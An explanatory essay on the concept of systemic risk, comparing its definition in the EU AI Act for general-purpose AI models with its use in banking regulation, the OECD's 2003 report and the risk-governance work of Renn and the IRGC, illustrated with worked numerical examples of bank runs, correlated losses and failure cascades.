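# Systemic risk in risk-governance scholarship and in the EU AI Act

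## What the AI Act calls systemic risk, and where the term came from

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, not just one of its parts. Economists used the term first, for banking crises. From about 2003, the OECD, the International Risk Governance Council and other bodies extended it to energy supply, public health, transport and many other systems that society depends on. In 2024 the European Union adopted the term in its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT.

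Both uses of "systemic risk" concern large-scale harm, but risk scholars look for the danger in the connections between the parts of a system, while the EU's lawmakers tied it to what a model can do. Here, "systemic risk in the legal sense" refers to the Act's definition, and "systemic risk in the risk-governance sense" means a risk that arises from, or spreads through, the connections within and between systems, so that a local failure can disable the whole.

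### The text of the Act

The legal definition is a single long sentence, point 65 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, with several conditions packed into it.

The first condition is that the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. A danger that any small, single-purpose program would pose equally is therefore not a systemic risk in the legal sense, however serious it is.

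The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, roughly how many people and firms use them, or from harm that has already happened or that someone could reasonably foresee. The harm can be to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. This list covers almost any serious public harm.

Finally, the harm must be able to propagate at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's provider to those who build on the model and those who use the result. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. If a popular model tends to write code with a certain security hole, for example, that hole can turn up in the products of thousands of firms that have never trained a model.

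The definition of systemic risk depends on the meaning of high-impact capabilities. Under point 64 of the same article, a model has them if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models on record. The standard is relative to those models, so it rises as they improve. It does not specify any particular skill or level of danger.

That kind of comparison is hard to apply to a new model, so the lawmakers added a numerical threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, a general-purpose AI model counts as having systemic risk if technical evaluation, including benchmarks, shows that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers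 in the format computers usually use for decimals.

The figure of 10^25 floating-point operations is a total, but commentators sometimes mistake it for a speed because engineers rate chips in floating-point operations per second and use nearly the same abbreviation for both. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days. The total is the same in both cases, and so is the legal result. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reports that the Commission defines these models as ones with "very advanced computing capabilities", but the Act refers to the model's capabilities and uses computing only as a proxy for them.

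In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, the lawmakers explained why they used training computation as a stand-in for capability. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after it is on the market and in use. The amount of training computation is available sooner, and at the time of the Act it was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. The count includes all computation meant to make the model more capable before release, so it covers fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. Under the same recital, the threshold is an initial one, which the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. Without adjustment it would stop tracking point 64, because as training runs grow, more models pass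 10^25 without being close to the best of their day.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that qualify by evaluation. It must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII (Mishcon de Reya). The first criteria are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the computation used for training. Others cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark performance, its autonomy and the tools it can access. The last two are whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the market and how many registered end users it has. The Commission is to presume a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

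So a model below the computing threshold can still be placed in the category, partly because of how widely people use it. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition on high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, the provider can argue that the model does not belong in the category. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

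Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate and adversarially test it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

### What is in force in December 2026

All of these provisions are in force. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, a change covered in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). On 24 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), by the lawyer Andreas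 Mätzler, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Shortly before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. High-risk systems are a separate category with their own rules, so the postponement does not affect models with systemic risk. The amendments did not change points 64 and 65 of Article 3, Articles 51, 52 and 55, or Annex XIII. In the chapter on general-purpose models, they changed one paragraph, on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Providers can use these codes, such as the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, to show that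 they meet their duties. The Commission must now publish its assessment of a code and can no longer approve one through a formal implementing act.

The threshold was still 10^25 in the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, with no sign of a change since. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. The Commission has said it might change the value or add other thresholds so that the rule continues to single out the most advanced models. Its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, has done some of the groundwork. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists six of the centre's reports, whose subjects include the computing threshold and the use of reach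 as a criterion.

It is less clear whether the Commission has ever designated a model under Annex XIII. The extra questions that Mätzler describes show that the AI Office already treats some models as carrying systemic risk, but a model can enter that category through its capabilities or training computation, without a decision by the Commission.

### A late addition

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained none of this. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, put strict requirements on high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and required transparency for some others. A model that can both draft contracts and debug software has no single intended purpose, so the scheme had no obvious place for it.

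The member states had begun to discuss general-purpose systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and their joint position of December 2022 included some provisions on such systems. The spread of ChatGPT then pushed the question to the centre of the negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for what it called foundation models. That November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. In December 2023 the negotiators settled on two tiers of duties, with modest ones for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. When the Council announced the deal, it described the upper tier as "high-impact" foundation models that could spread systemic risks along the value chain, a description that already contained most of the vocabulary of Article 3(65).

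The drafters put together the category quickly, so they probably borrowed its name. The Digital Services Act of 2022 already required very large online platforms to assess "systemic risks", which in that law include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections and public health. That law may well have been a closer model for the drafters than finance, where the term was used earlier.

### Banks and the banking system

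The economist George Kaufman and the legal scholar Kenneth Scott gave a widely used definition in *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?* (2003). They defined systemic risk as the probability of breakdowns in an entire system rather than in individual parts. It shows up as correlation, with most or all of the parts failing together.

A bank run illustrates the distinction. A hypothetical bank owes its depositors €100 million. It holds €10 million in cash and €98 million in loans, so on paper its assets exceed its debts by €8 million. On an ordinary day, a few depositors ask for their money and get it. Then a rumour spreads, and depositors ask for €40 million at once. The bank pays out its €10 million in cash and has to raise the other €30 million by selling loans. Buyers who know it is desperate offer 70 cents on the euro, so it has to sell nearly €43 million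 of loans. It then has about €55 million in loans against the €60 million it still owes, which makes it insolvent even if the rumour was false.

If one bank fails and the damage spreads no further, the banking system keeps working and payments still go through. The owners lose their stake, a guarantee fund may compensate the depositors, and borrowers go to another bank.

The system fails when other banks fail too, and Kaufman and Scott distinguished several ways this can happen. A second bank can fail because it lent the first more than it could afford to lose, and its failure can then bring down a third. Trouble can also spread between banks that owe each other nothing. People who see one bank in trouble start to ask which others hold similar loans, and they may withdraw their money from sound and unsound banks alike until they can tell which is which. Or one large shock, such as a deep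 recession, may hit nearly every bank at once.

Forced sales make this worse. If they push down the market price of such loans by 10 per cent, a bank with the same books as the first one, €98 million in loans and €8 million to spare, loses €9.8 million before any depositor withdraws money. At some point businesses can no longer pay wages or suppliers, and the damage spreads beyond the financial sector.

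Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly examined banks one at a time, which can miss all of these routes. As part of its response, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 to oversee the financial system as a whole. Under the board's founding regulation, Regulation 1092/2010, a risk is systemic if it could disrupt the financial system and have "serious negative consequences" for the EU's internal market and the real economy. It adds that all types of financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree, so systemic importance does not depend on size alone.

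The 2024 definition in the AI Act resembles the 2010 one, since both refer to the EU's market and to harm well beyond the industry concerned. But where the 2010 text specifies a breakdown of the financial system, the AI Act specifies the source of the risk, a model's capabilities, and does not require any particular system to break down.

### Conventional and systemic risk

Outside finance, the term is used mostly in the field of risk governance, which studies the actors, rules and processes by which a society collects information about risks, discusses them and decides what to do. Scholars in the field contrast systemic risk with conventional risk, whose damage and probability can be reasonably estimated and which people can manage with measures aimed at it alone.

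House fires are a good example of a conventional risk. If 10,000 houses each have a 1 in 500 chance of burning down in a given year, an insurer should expect 20 fires a year. If the fires are independent, the number will rarely be far from 20, and a reserve large enough for 40 is ample. Smoke alarms reduce the number, and an alarm in one house works whether or not the neighbours have one.

Suppose instead that all the houses share a hidden flaw, which does nothing in most years but burns down every one of them once in 500 years, on average. Each house still has a 1 in 500 chance of burning in any year, and the average is still 20 fires a year. Multiplying probability by damage for each house therefore gives the same result for both towns. But when the bad year comes, the insurer with a reserve for 40 fires is certain to be ruined, and the town probably will be too, since the fire station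 and the hospital will also burn. The relation between the houses has changed, and an inspector who examines each house without comparing it with the others cannot see this.

In this example, someone could at least work out the odds, given the flaw. In a real power grid or banking system, the connections are often unknown, or they shift as people react to the first failures, so the probabilities are uncertain too. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk in the conventional way, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. That definition works well for a product with a known fault, but it is harder to apply where the harm depends on how thousands of other firms and users are connected, and none of them can see the whole system or has the power to change it. Such difficulties led risk scholars to write about governance, which involves many parties, as well as about how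 the owner of a risk manages it.

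## The OECD in 2003: risks to the systems on which society depends

The OECD's *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) defines a systemic risk as one that "affects the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. The definition depends on what the risk damages, whatever its cause. A flood, a virus and a bomb all count if they put a region's hospitals or power grid out of action. An ordinary car crash is not systemic, because its effect on society is isolated.

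The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body of mostly rich countries that studies policy for its members' governments. Its staff did the work between 2000 and 2002 as a "Futures Project". The project covered natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, and was the organisation's first study of risk across so many sectors. The steering group had members from 19 government departments and agencies, seven companies and three international organisations.

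The OECD's 2003 report left out financial markets, where the term "systemic risk" had come from, as well as inflation, unsustainable public finances and political instability. It covered only threats to life, health, property, infrastructure and the environment. Banks still appear, but mostly as firms that a disaster might put out of action, or as an example of how countries can agree on safety rules.

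### Four forces and five problems

The OECD treated every risk as a combination of the probability of a hazard (a potentially harmful event) and vulnerability (the damage that people and systems would suffer if it happened). It expected four forces to change both over the following decades.

One force was demographic change. Projections at the time showed the world's population growing from 6 billion to 9 billion by 2050, with nearly all the growth in the cities of developing countries. Forty of the 50 fastest-growing cities were in earthquake zones. Global warming, water shortages and the loss of species were changing the environment. New technology connected distant places and often spread before anyone had thought through its effects. The last force was socioeconomic change. Governments were selling off utilities, some industries were becoming more concentrated, and poverty persisted.

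These forces can offset or compound one another. People who move to a place without proper housing, water or health care strain the land around them. That makes the next disaster worse, which further disrupts services and causes more people to move. The OECD gave the Venezuelan floods of December 1999, which killed 30,000 people, as an example.

It is less certain how much the danger had already grown. The OECD cited estimates that the yearly cost of disasters rose from $2 billion in the 1960s to $70 billion in the 1990s. But it did not adjust its own charts of disaster costs for inflation, and it acknowledged that better observation explained part of the rise in recorded disasters. Its case for a new kind of risk therefore depends more on its reasoning about how harm spreads than on these trends.

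The OECD derived five problems for risk managers from the four forces. Mobility and connectedness make risks more complex, and concentration puts more people and assets in the path of a single event. Conditions change, so past records become a poor guide. Responsibilities shift between the state and private firms. After Britain privatised its railways, for example, an operator, a regulator and some 25 contractors all had a role in safety without a clear division of tasks. Finally, public reaction can account for much of the cost, as it did when mad cow disease frightened European consumers in the late 1990s.

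Connectedness and concentration matter most to the meaning of "systemic" because they explain how damage in one place can harm a whole system.

### Connectedness

The OECD used "complexity" to mean the number of potential interactions that might influence a hazard or its consequences. That number grows much faster than the number of parts in the system. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, not counting interactions among three or more parts.

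Harm can travel through any connection. At the start of the 1990s, a ship carrying contaminated water from Asia brought cholera to Latin America, where it killed about 11,000 people. The OECD also credited connections with faster warnings and better-organised rescues. It thought a failure was highly unlikely to spread through an entire network, partly because of better design, but warned that damage could reach a few critical nodes, on which many other parts depend, and do great harm from there.

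The OECD drew on the American sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* to explain how accidents happen in complex systems. In Perrow's account, an accident often begins with two or more failures that the designers had foreseen separately but never together. Nobody has the resources to check every combination, so many connections remain unknown until the failures occur together, when it is too late to contain the accident. Operators unaware of the connection may also misread the warning signs and take a "corrective" step that makes matters worse.

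Parts of a system with no direct link can fail together if the same shock hits both. After the 1999 storms in France, engineers took much longer to restore electricity because the storms had also disrupted the transport networks. Planners who assumed that repair crews would have open roads would not have seen this problem in advance.

### Concentration

The OECD argues that concentration gathers risk in one place, whereas diversity spreads it over space and time. One of its examples is oil transport. If a supertanker and several smaller ships have the same total capacity and the same level of safety, an accident to the supertanker does more damage than an accident to one of the smaller ships.

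Suppose, for illustration, that 300,000 tonnes of oil can be carried by one supertanker or split equally among six smaller ships, and that any ship has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its cargo on a voyage. The expected loss is 300 tonnes either way. The supertanker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all the oil at once, whereas if the six ships fail independently, the chance of losing all of it is one in a billion billion. However, a spill of some kind is nearly six times as likely with six ships. Diversity thus makes a catastrophe far less likely but small accidents more frequent. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would do more than six times the harm of a small accident, as it usually would in systems that society cannot do without.

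The same reasoning applies to computers. Networks that all use the same software are more vulnerable to a virus, because the flaw that lets it into one lets it into the rest. The result is a correlated failure, in which many users fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. Connections and concentration reinforce each other here, since the links between networks spread the virus and the shared software lets it do damage wherever it arrives.

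The OECD concluded that safety has to improve dramatically as concentration increases. It doubted that this would happen on its own, because companies and regions in fierce competition may put short-term profit ahead of long-term reliability.

### Risk assessments that follow a single line

Most risk assessments of the time were badly suited to this kind of harm. According to the OECD, they typically assumed a more or less linear path from one well-identified source to one endpoint, such as from a chemical to an illness. They neglected long-term effects and effects outside the system under study, and they either left out human behaviour or reduced it to a standard pattern.

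They also relied heavily on the past. Flood planners, for instance, estimated the once-in-a-century flood from old records of a river's flow. In July 1997 the flow in the Oder and two other central European rivers exceeded the level planners expected once in a thousand years. The following January, an ice storm deposited 100 millimetres of freezing rain in Quebec, where the once-a-century estimate was 15 millimetres. The OECD did not blame climate change for any single event, but if such extremes became more common, estimates based on old records would be wrong.

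A further difficulty is nonlinearity, where the effect is not proportional to the cause. By one estimate in the report, if a wind of 200 kilometres an hour becomes 10 per cent faster, the damage can rise by 150 per cent. An assessor who assumed that damage was proportional to wind speed would underestimate that increase by a factor of 15.

The OECD described the standard way of estimating earthquake losses. Modellers first catalogue possible earthquakes, then classify the buildings in the endangered area, which are the model's exposed assets. They estimate how badly each earthquake would damage the buildings and add up the casualties, displaced people and economic losses.

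On 21 September 1999 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck ChiChi in Taiwan. It disrupted the production of computer memory chips for only two weeks but caused a worldwide shortage. Wholesalers who did not know how bad the damage was hoarded chips, and the price more than quadrupled. The science park at Hsinchu, 110 kilometres from ChiChi, closed for several days because damage to a distant transmission tower and a switching station had cut off its power supply from the south of the island. The interruption cost up to $100 million a day, and more as the shortage reached computer makers.

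This was a cascade, a chain in which one part's failure causes others, often in other sectors. The damage passed from the ground to the power grid, then to the chip factories, and then to computer makers on other continents. Some of the damage came from the hoarding, which no one could have predicted from a survey of buildings. The OECD considered the event a near miss, since an earthquake centred on Hsinchu would have disrupted chip supplies for months.

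Such a chain is easier to find afterwards than beforehand. The OECD admitted that estimating indirect damage takes vast amounts of data and expertise from many disciplines. Engineers try to list every sequence of events that could lead to an accident in a nuclear power station, but even they leave out the least likely ones to keep the task manageable. An open economy has far more connections than a reactor. The OECD's criticism therefore does not lead to a method for finding every cascade, and the OECD put much of its effort into limiting the damage from those that nobody foresees.

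### Spare capacity and difference

A system's owners can protect it either by strengthening its weak points, for example by reinforcing a dam, or by changing what the OECD called its "architecture" so that the whole keeps working when a part fails. The second approach includes redundancy (spare parts or routes that can take over) and diversity.

The report's case study on terrorism shows why a system needs both. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, banks in the United States had redundancy in the form of back-up sites that could keep their business running if the main site failed. Quite often the attacks affected the back-up site as well. Other banks found that they had not kept the computers and software at their back-up sites up to date.

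The two sites were in danger because of what they had in common, like the houses that shared a hidden flaw. After the attacks, American banks began to plan for events that affect a very wide area. They moved towards having several different means of communication and two or more working sites, preferably far apart, that could each take over from the other.

Spare capacity costs money every day but is useful only in a crisis, so the OECD expected pressure for efficiency to reduce it. For example, American air traffic control had 20 long-distance centres that could each operate independently, which prevented a security incident at one from spreading to the others. But the authorities were under growing pressure to link the centres' computer systems to make them more efficient. To counter such pressures, the OECD recommended that governments use competition policy, public procurement and infrastructure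 policy to support diversity.

### Precaution and co-operation

Redundancy and diversity help when people know which system they need to protect. For dangers whose size scientists could not yet determine, the OECD turned to precaution, the principle that a lack of full certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious and irreversible damage.

One approach is to learn first and act later. Radiation protection developed this way. Before the Second World War, the United States allowed exposed workers 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year. It lowered the limit to 15 in 1948, and in 1959 an international commission proposed 5. Each step followed new concerns or evidence about harm, so workers had already received doses that later standards would have forbidden.

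The other strategy is to act first and learn later. In the 1970s, scientists who had learned how to combine DNA from different organisms voluntarily suspended some of their experiments. At a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, they sorted experiments by their possible danger and matched each class with a level of containment. The official guidelines that followed were extremely strict at first, but the authorities relaxed them for one class of experiments after another. This approach risks losing benefits if the danger turns out to be small. The OECD wanted common international rules for precaution, partly because governments could otherwise use precaution as an excuse to evade trade agreements or as a substitute for scientific assessment.

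The case study on infectious diseases gives another, more basic reason for international co-operation. Rich countries had concentrated on health within their own borders, while microbes elsewhere multiplied, mutated and returned more resistant to drugs. Even a country with an excellent health service could import drug-resistant infections. International surveillance depended on the quality of national systems, and reports of outbreaks could take from 1 to 215 days to reach the World Health Organisation. The OECD therefore recommended sharing knowledge and technology with poorer countries, which would also benefit the rich ones.

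### How large is large enough?

Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, had contributed a paper to the OECD's project. In *Things are different today* (2017), Renn, Lucas and colleagues credited the OECD with taking the concept of systemic risk out of finance into a much wider context, but called its definition little more than a preliminary hint. In their view, the OECD had not addressed how large an impact must be to count as systemic, how large a group of people must be to count as a society, or how strongly the group must depend on a system for it to matter. They saw no plausible way to answer these questions.

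Some cases are hard to classify. A burst pipe that leaves one street without water for a day affects the water supply, on which society depends. A fire in the only hospital on an island of 2,000 people is a disaster for the islanders but hardly noticeable to the rest of the country. A city depends on both its trams and its electricity, but it can manage a month without trams far more easily than a week without electricity.

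The OECD set no thresholds for any of this, so the objection succeeds as a criticism of the definition. It is less convincing against the whole report, which contains parts of an answer. The OECD suggested comparing the size of the impact with the size of the society. The Polish floods of 1997 cost close to $3 billion, a medium-sized disaster in absolute terms but a major one for Poland, because it was 3 per cent of national income. By the same reasoning, the hospital fire can be a major disaster for the island and a minor one for the country. On dependence, the OECD pointed to cases where a vital component fails and no alternative is readily available. This distinguishes the trams, which buses can replace, from the electricity.

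The OECD valued the idea of a system because it draws attention to how a disturbance grows, spreads past its original boundaries and combines with other disturbances. The damage from the Chi-Chi earthquake grew as it passed from one industry to the next, whereas the trouble from a burst pipe stays in the street and ends when someone repairs the pipe. An analyst can look for that difference without first setting a minimum death toll or financial loss.

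This answer creates a problem for the OECD, however, because its definition does not include the mechanisms. Under the OECD's wording, an earthquake that destroyed only a region's hospitals would be a systemic risk, just like one that caused a worldwide shortage of chips. The OECD wanted terms that most experts across many fields could accept, which may explain why it kept the definition so broad. Renn and colleagues did not ask for a single standard definition either, but they wanted concepts clear enough to use, and they looked for them in how a system behaves.

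## Renn and the IRGC: risks defined by how a system behaves

Some risk scholars identify a systemic risk by how a disturbance grows, where it spreads, and whether the system can return to its earlier state. A burst pipe and a bank run both disrupt something society depends on, but only the bank run reinforces itself, as withdrawals prompt more withdrawals. Ortwin Renn developed this position with co-authors over about twenty years. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss-based body that advises governments and companies on handling risk, adopted much of it in 2018.

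### From ambiguity to tipping points

Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, characterized systemic risks by high complexity, uncertainty, ambiguity and ripple effects. *Conceptualizing social risk in relation to climate change and assisted ecosystem adaptation* explains what the first three terms mean in risk research. A problem is complex when many causes and feedback loops lie between the source and the harm, so that nobody can predict the outcome from one component. A problem is uncertain when large gaps in knowledge remain, or when systems respond differently to the same stimulus. A problem is ambiguous when people hold competing views of what it means.

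Ripple effects are the further harms that follow the original one. The idea came from earlier research on how people talk about danger, including a framework that Renn helped write. According to *The social amplification of risk framework*, that framework already described how one harm sets off another across interconnected systems, partly through what people tell one another. In *Systemic Risks*, Renn (2016) used the example of mad cow disease. British consumers refused to eat beef despite evidence that it posed little danger to them, and the losses spread from farms to animal feed makers and then to the national economy and politics.

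The 2006 account had two problems. First, uncertainty and ambiguity describe the people who study and argue about a risk, so better research could make a risk less "systemic" without any change in the system. Second, Klinke and Renn wrote that the term denotes the "embeddedness of any risk" to health or the environment in a wider social and economic context. Taken literally, this covers every such risk. Renn used almost the same words in an undated interview with StrategicRISK, a magazine for risk managers.

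By 2016, Renn described systemic risks as global, highly interconnected, nonlinear and stochastic. "Stochastic" means that the same starting conditions can lead to different outcomes by chance. He had dropped ambiguity from his earlier list and now treated ripple effects as a typical consequence. In 2017, Renn and colleagues kept the four properties and added that the nonlinear relations often involve unknown tipping points, thresholds beyond which a system moves to a different state and may not return when the cause is gone.

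The older vocabulary remained in use alongside the new one. In 2020 Renn and six colleagues published "Systemic Risks from Different Perspectives", which combined views from physics, engineering, biology, human ecology and the social sciences. It again described systemic risks as complex, uncertain and ambiguous, with effects that reach beyond the system where they began. Renn and his colleagues argued that no single number can express such a risk, and recommended several indicators and a range of scenarios instead. The article later opened a special issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. According to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *Systemic Risk* (2022), the main message of the issue was that systemic risks in different fields share characteristics that can guide how people assess and govern them.

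Some other lists include items that have little to do with how a system behaves. The Society for Risk Analysis (2020) named five attributes, the last of which was inadequate policy. Renn's 2021 article *New challenges for risk analysis. Systemic risks* adds that systemic risks often receive less public attention than they deserve. Both points may be true, but press coverage, for example, does not make a financial system more stable.

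Liu and Renn (2025) gave the most recent version in *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk*, and they report a consensus among scholars on it. This version still lists four properties. Systemic risks arise in complex networks with many interacting causes and feedback loops. Their effects are strongly nonlinear, with several possible stable states. The risks cross boundaries, and they involve chance and deep uncertainty about causes and consequences.

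### Does a systemic risk have to be global?

In 2016 and 2017, the first property on Renn and colleagues' list was that systemic risks are global. They had in mind climate change, the financial crisis and international tensions that could lead to a third world war. They thought smaller cases, such as industrial accidents, might help improve the concept later.

The requirement that systemic risks be global did not last long. Lucas, Renn and Jaeger (2018), in *Systemic Risks*, listed the same properties as the 2017 article but replaced "global" with "transboundary". They credited the list to that article and did not comment on the change. The IRGC wrote "potentially global" the same year, meaning that borders do not confine the risk. For Liu and Renn, the boundaries can also lie between sectors of society or scientific disciplines.

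A blackout that spreads through one country's electricity grid and stops its trains and hospitals fails the 2017 test because it is not global. It passes the 2025 test because the harm moves from one sector to others. The later wording fits the scholars' own examples better, since Lucas and colleagues discussed the electricity grids of Switzerland and Italy. But it also drops the requirement that excluded the most risks, since few harms are global and many systems have complex causes, nonlinear effects and an element of chance.

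### Many small actions and a few large variables

Renn and colleagues' most important addition in 2017 was the argument that systemic risks are caused by the interplay between many individual actions and a few system-wide conditions, which changes outside the system can disturb. They took this idea from physics and chemistry.

One example Renn and colleagues give is a liquid heated from below. Under gentle heat, the molecules move at random and the liquid as a whole stays still. Once the temperature difference between the bottom and the top passes a threshold, the liquid begins to turn over in regular cells. The molecules create this pattern, which then carries them along, and Renn and colleagues call this circular causality. A few numbers can describe the pattern despite the enormous number of molecules, but the direction in which each cell turns is random.

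In a society, people and firms take the place of the molecules. Together they produce prices, public opinion and institutions, which influence what each person and firm does. These large-scale variables can stay fairly steady for decades while some outside condition slowly changes. Eventually the old pattern becomes unstable and the system reaches a bifurcation, a point where several futures are possible. Small events that would normally cancel one another out can then decide which one happens.

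Renn and colleagues cite a simulation of Thai politics by the sociologist Nicole Saam. Each simulated citizen favours either democracy or military rule, and the chance that a citizen switches sides depends on what the others think and on their shared circumstances. The simulation produced long stable periods interrupted by successful or failed coups, similar to the pattern in the Thai data.

Their main example, however, is the financial crisis of 2008. In the decades before it, globalisation tied banks more closely together and weakened national regulators' control. Private debt grew. Rising inequality within countries increased the demand for credit and led governments to support lending to avoid social tensions. Renn and colleagues found no comparable evidence that government debt contributed to the crisis. Economists called this period "the great moderation" because it was so stable, but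 by 2008 the financial system could either have continued on its course or broken down. The rapid events that bankrupted the American investment bank Lehman Brothers that September tipped it towards breakdown. Governments and central banks took dramatic action because they thought the whole system could collapse, with catastrophic results.

If this account is right, the long calm before 2008 was poor evidence of safety, and regulators should watch the slow variables as well as individual banks. One rule in Basel III, the international agreement on bank regulation that followed the crisis, does this by adjusting the capital banks must hold according to how far the ratio of credit to national income has risen above its trend.

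The role of chance is harder to establish. Lehman failed after deliberate decisions by its managers, its potential buyers and the American government. Those decisions were random only in the sense that debt levels and interest rates did not determine them. Nobody can test what would have happened if Lehman had been rescued in 2008. If the system was as unstable as Renn and colleagues believe, the failure of some other bank might have set off the crisis a few months later, and debt would then be a more important cause than Lehman's bankruptcy.

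For Renn and colleagues, a systemic risk requires a judgement about the outcome as well as instability. People face a systemic risk if they believe that the possible futures at a global bifurcation include some that they consider catastrophic. A laser also passes a threshold when it begins to emit its beam, but nobody considers that a disaster. Renn and colleagues accept that people will disagree about which outcomes are catastrophic. Some would give up the world's coral reefs for enough economic growth, others would not for any amount, and neither group is irrational. Lucas and colleagues point out that one person's systemic risk can be another's opportunity, as when a dictatorship falls.

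Lucas and colleagues also require that the system provide services that people urgently need, which rules out the breakdown of a car or a sewing machine. This is close to the OECD's definition, which all three had criticised the year before. In practice, the dynamic account still depends on something like the OECD's idea, because the dynamics can explain how a system breaks down, but whether the breakdown matters depends on what people use the system for.

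### The IRGC's three kinds of risk

The IRGC's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) came out of workshops with more than 40 experts and offer practical advice to organisations. They use a definition from the sociologist Miguel Centeno and colleagues, who describe systemic risk as the threat that individual failures, accidents or disruptions pose to a system through contagion, in which failures cascade from one part to another.

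The IRGC expects such risks in complex adaptive systems. The parts of these systems respond to one another and to their surroundings, so nobody can understand the whole by studying each part separately. Patterns emerge that no one planned, as when thousands of drivers produce a traffic jam. Feedback can dampen or amplify a change. A system may also have several stable states and flip between them, which the IRGC calls a regime shift. A shift in one system can cause shifts in others, and human activity can set off shifts that also occur naturally.

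Losses from systemic risks also tend to be fat-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than under a bell curve. Wealth is fat-tailed, with some people owning many thousands of times the average, whereas height is close to a bell curve and no adult is ten times as tall as the average. If disaster losses are distributed like wealth, one or two events may cause most of the damage over a century, and an estimate based on ordinary years will be far too low.

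The IRGC compares systemic risks with two other kinds:

| | Conventional risks | Emerging risks | Systemic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Known and well defined | New, or known but appearing under new conditions | Individual failures or disruptions that threaten a system through contagion |
| Main features | Familiar patterns and proven ways to manage them | Unfamiliar, with uncertain causes, effects and probabilities | Complex causes, nonlinear effects and poor knowledge of the connections |
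| Examples | Bicycle theft, salmonella, car accidents, obesity | New products of synthetic biology, malaria at higher latitudes | The Aral Sea, the 2008 crisis, pandemics, cyber-security, climate change, loss of fish stocks |
| Response | Standard measures such as regulation | Early detection and readiness to revise decisions | Adaptation and transformation of the organisation and the system |

These categories overlap. The IRGC notes that some emerging risks need a systemic approach, and that people may at first see a systemic risk as an emerging one. A new virus could therefore count as an emerging risk at first and a systemic risk a few months later.

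A more serious difficulty is that the definition of systemic risk does not fit all the examples. Contagion describes the 2008 crisis and pandemics well, but the Aral Sea dried up because irrigation took too much of its water for decades, not because one part failed and infected the rest. The category therefore covers both failures that spread from part to part and slow pressures that push a whole system past a threshold, and the two behave differently even in simple mathematical models.

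### A cascade in numbers

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real system. Suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then causes R failures, which cause R² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is below 1.

At R = 0.5, the expected total is 2 failures. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Raising R by 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the expected damage ten times as large, even though the initial failure is no more likely. Above 1, each round of failures is on average larger than the last, and the cascade can grow without limit, although in a real system it would stop when no parts were left to fail. It may also die out early by chance.

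Cascade sizes vary widely around these averages. Suppose the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, a standard way to describe how many independent rare events occur. At R = 0.99, about half of all cascades stop after only one or two failures, but the average is still 100 because a few run into the thousands. As R approaches 1, the distribution of cascade sizes approaches a fat-tailed one. An operator with a long record of small incidents might conclude that the system contains failures well when it is close to the point at which it cannot.

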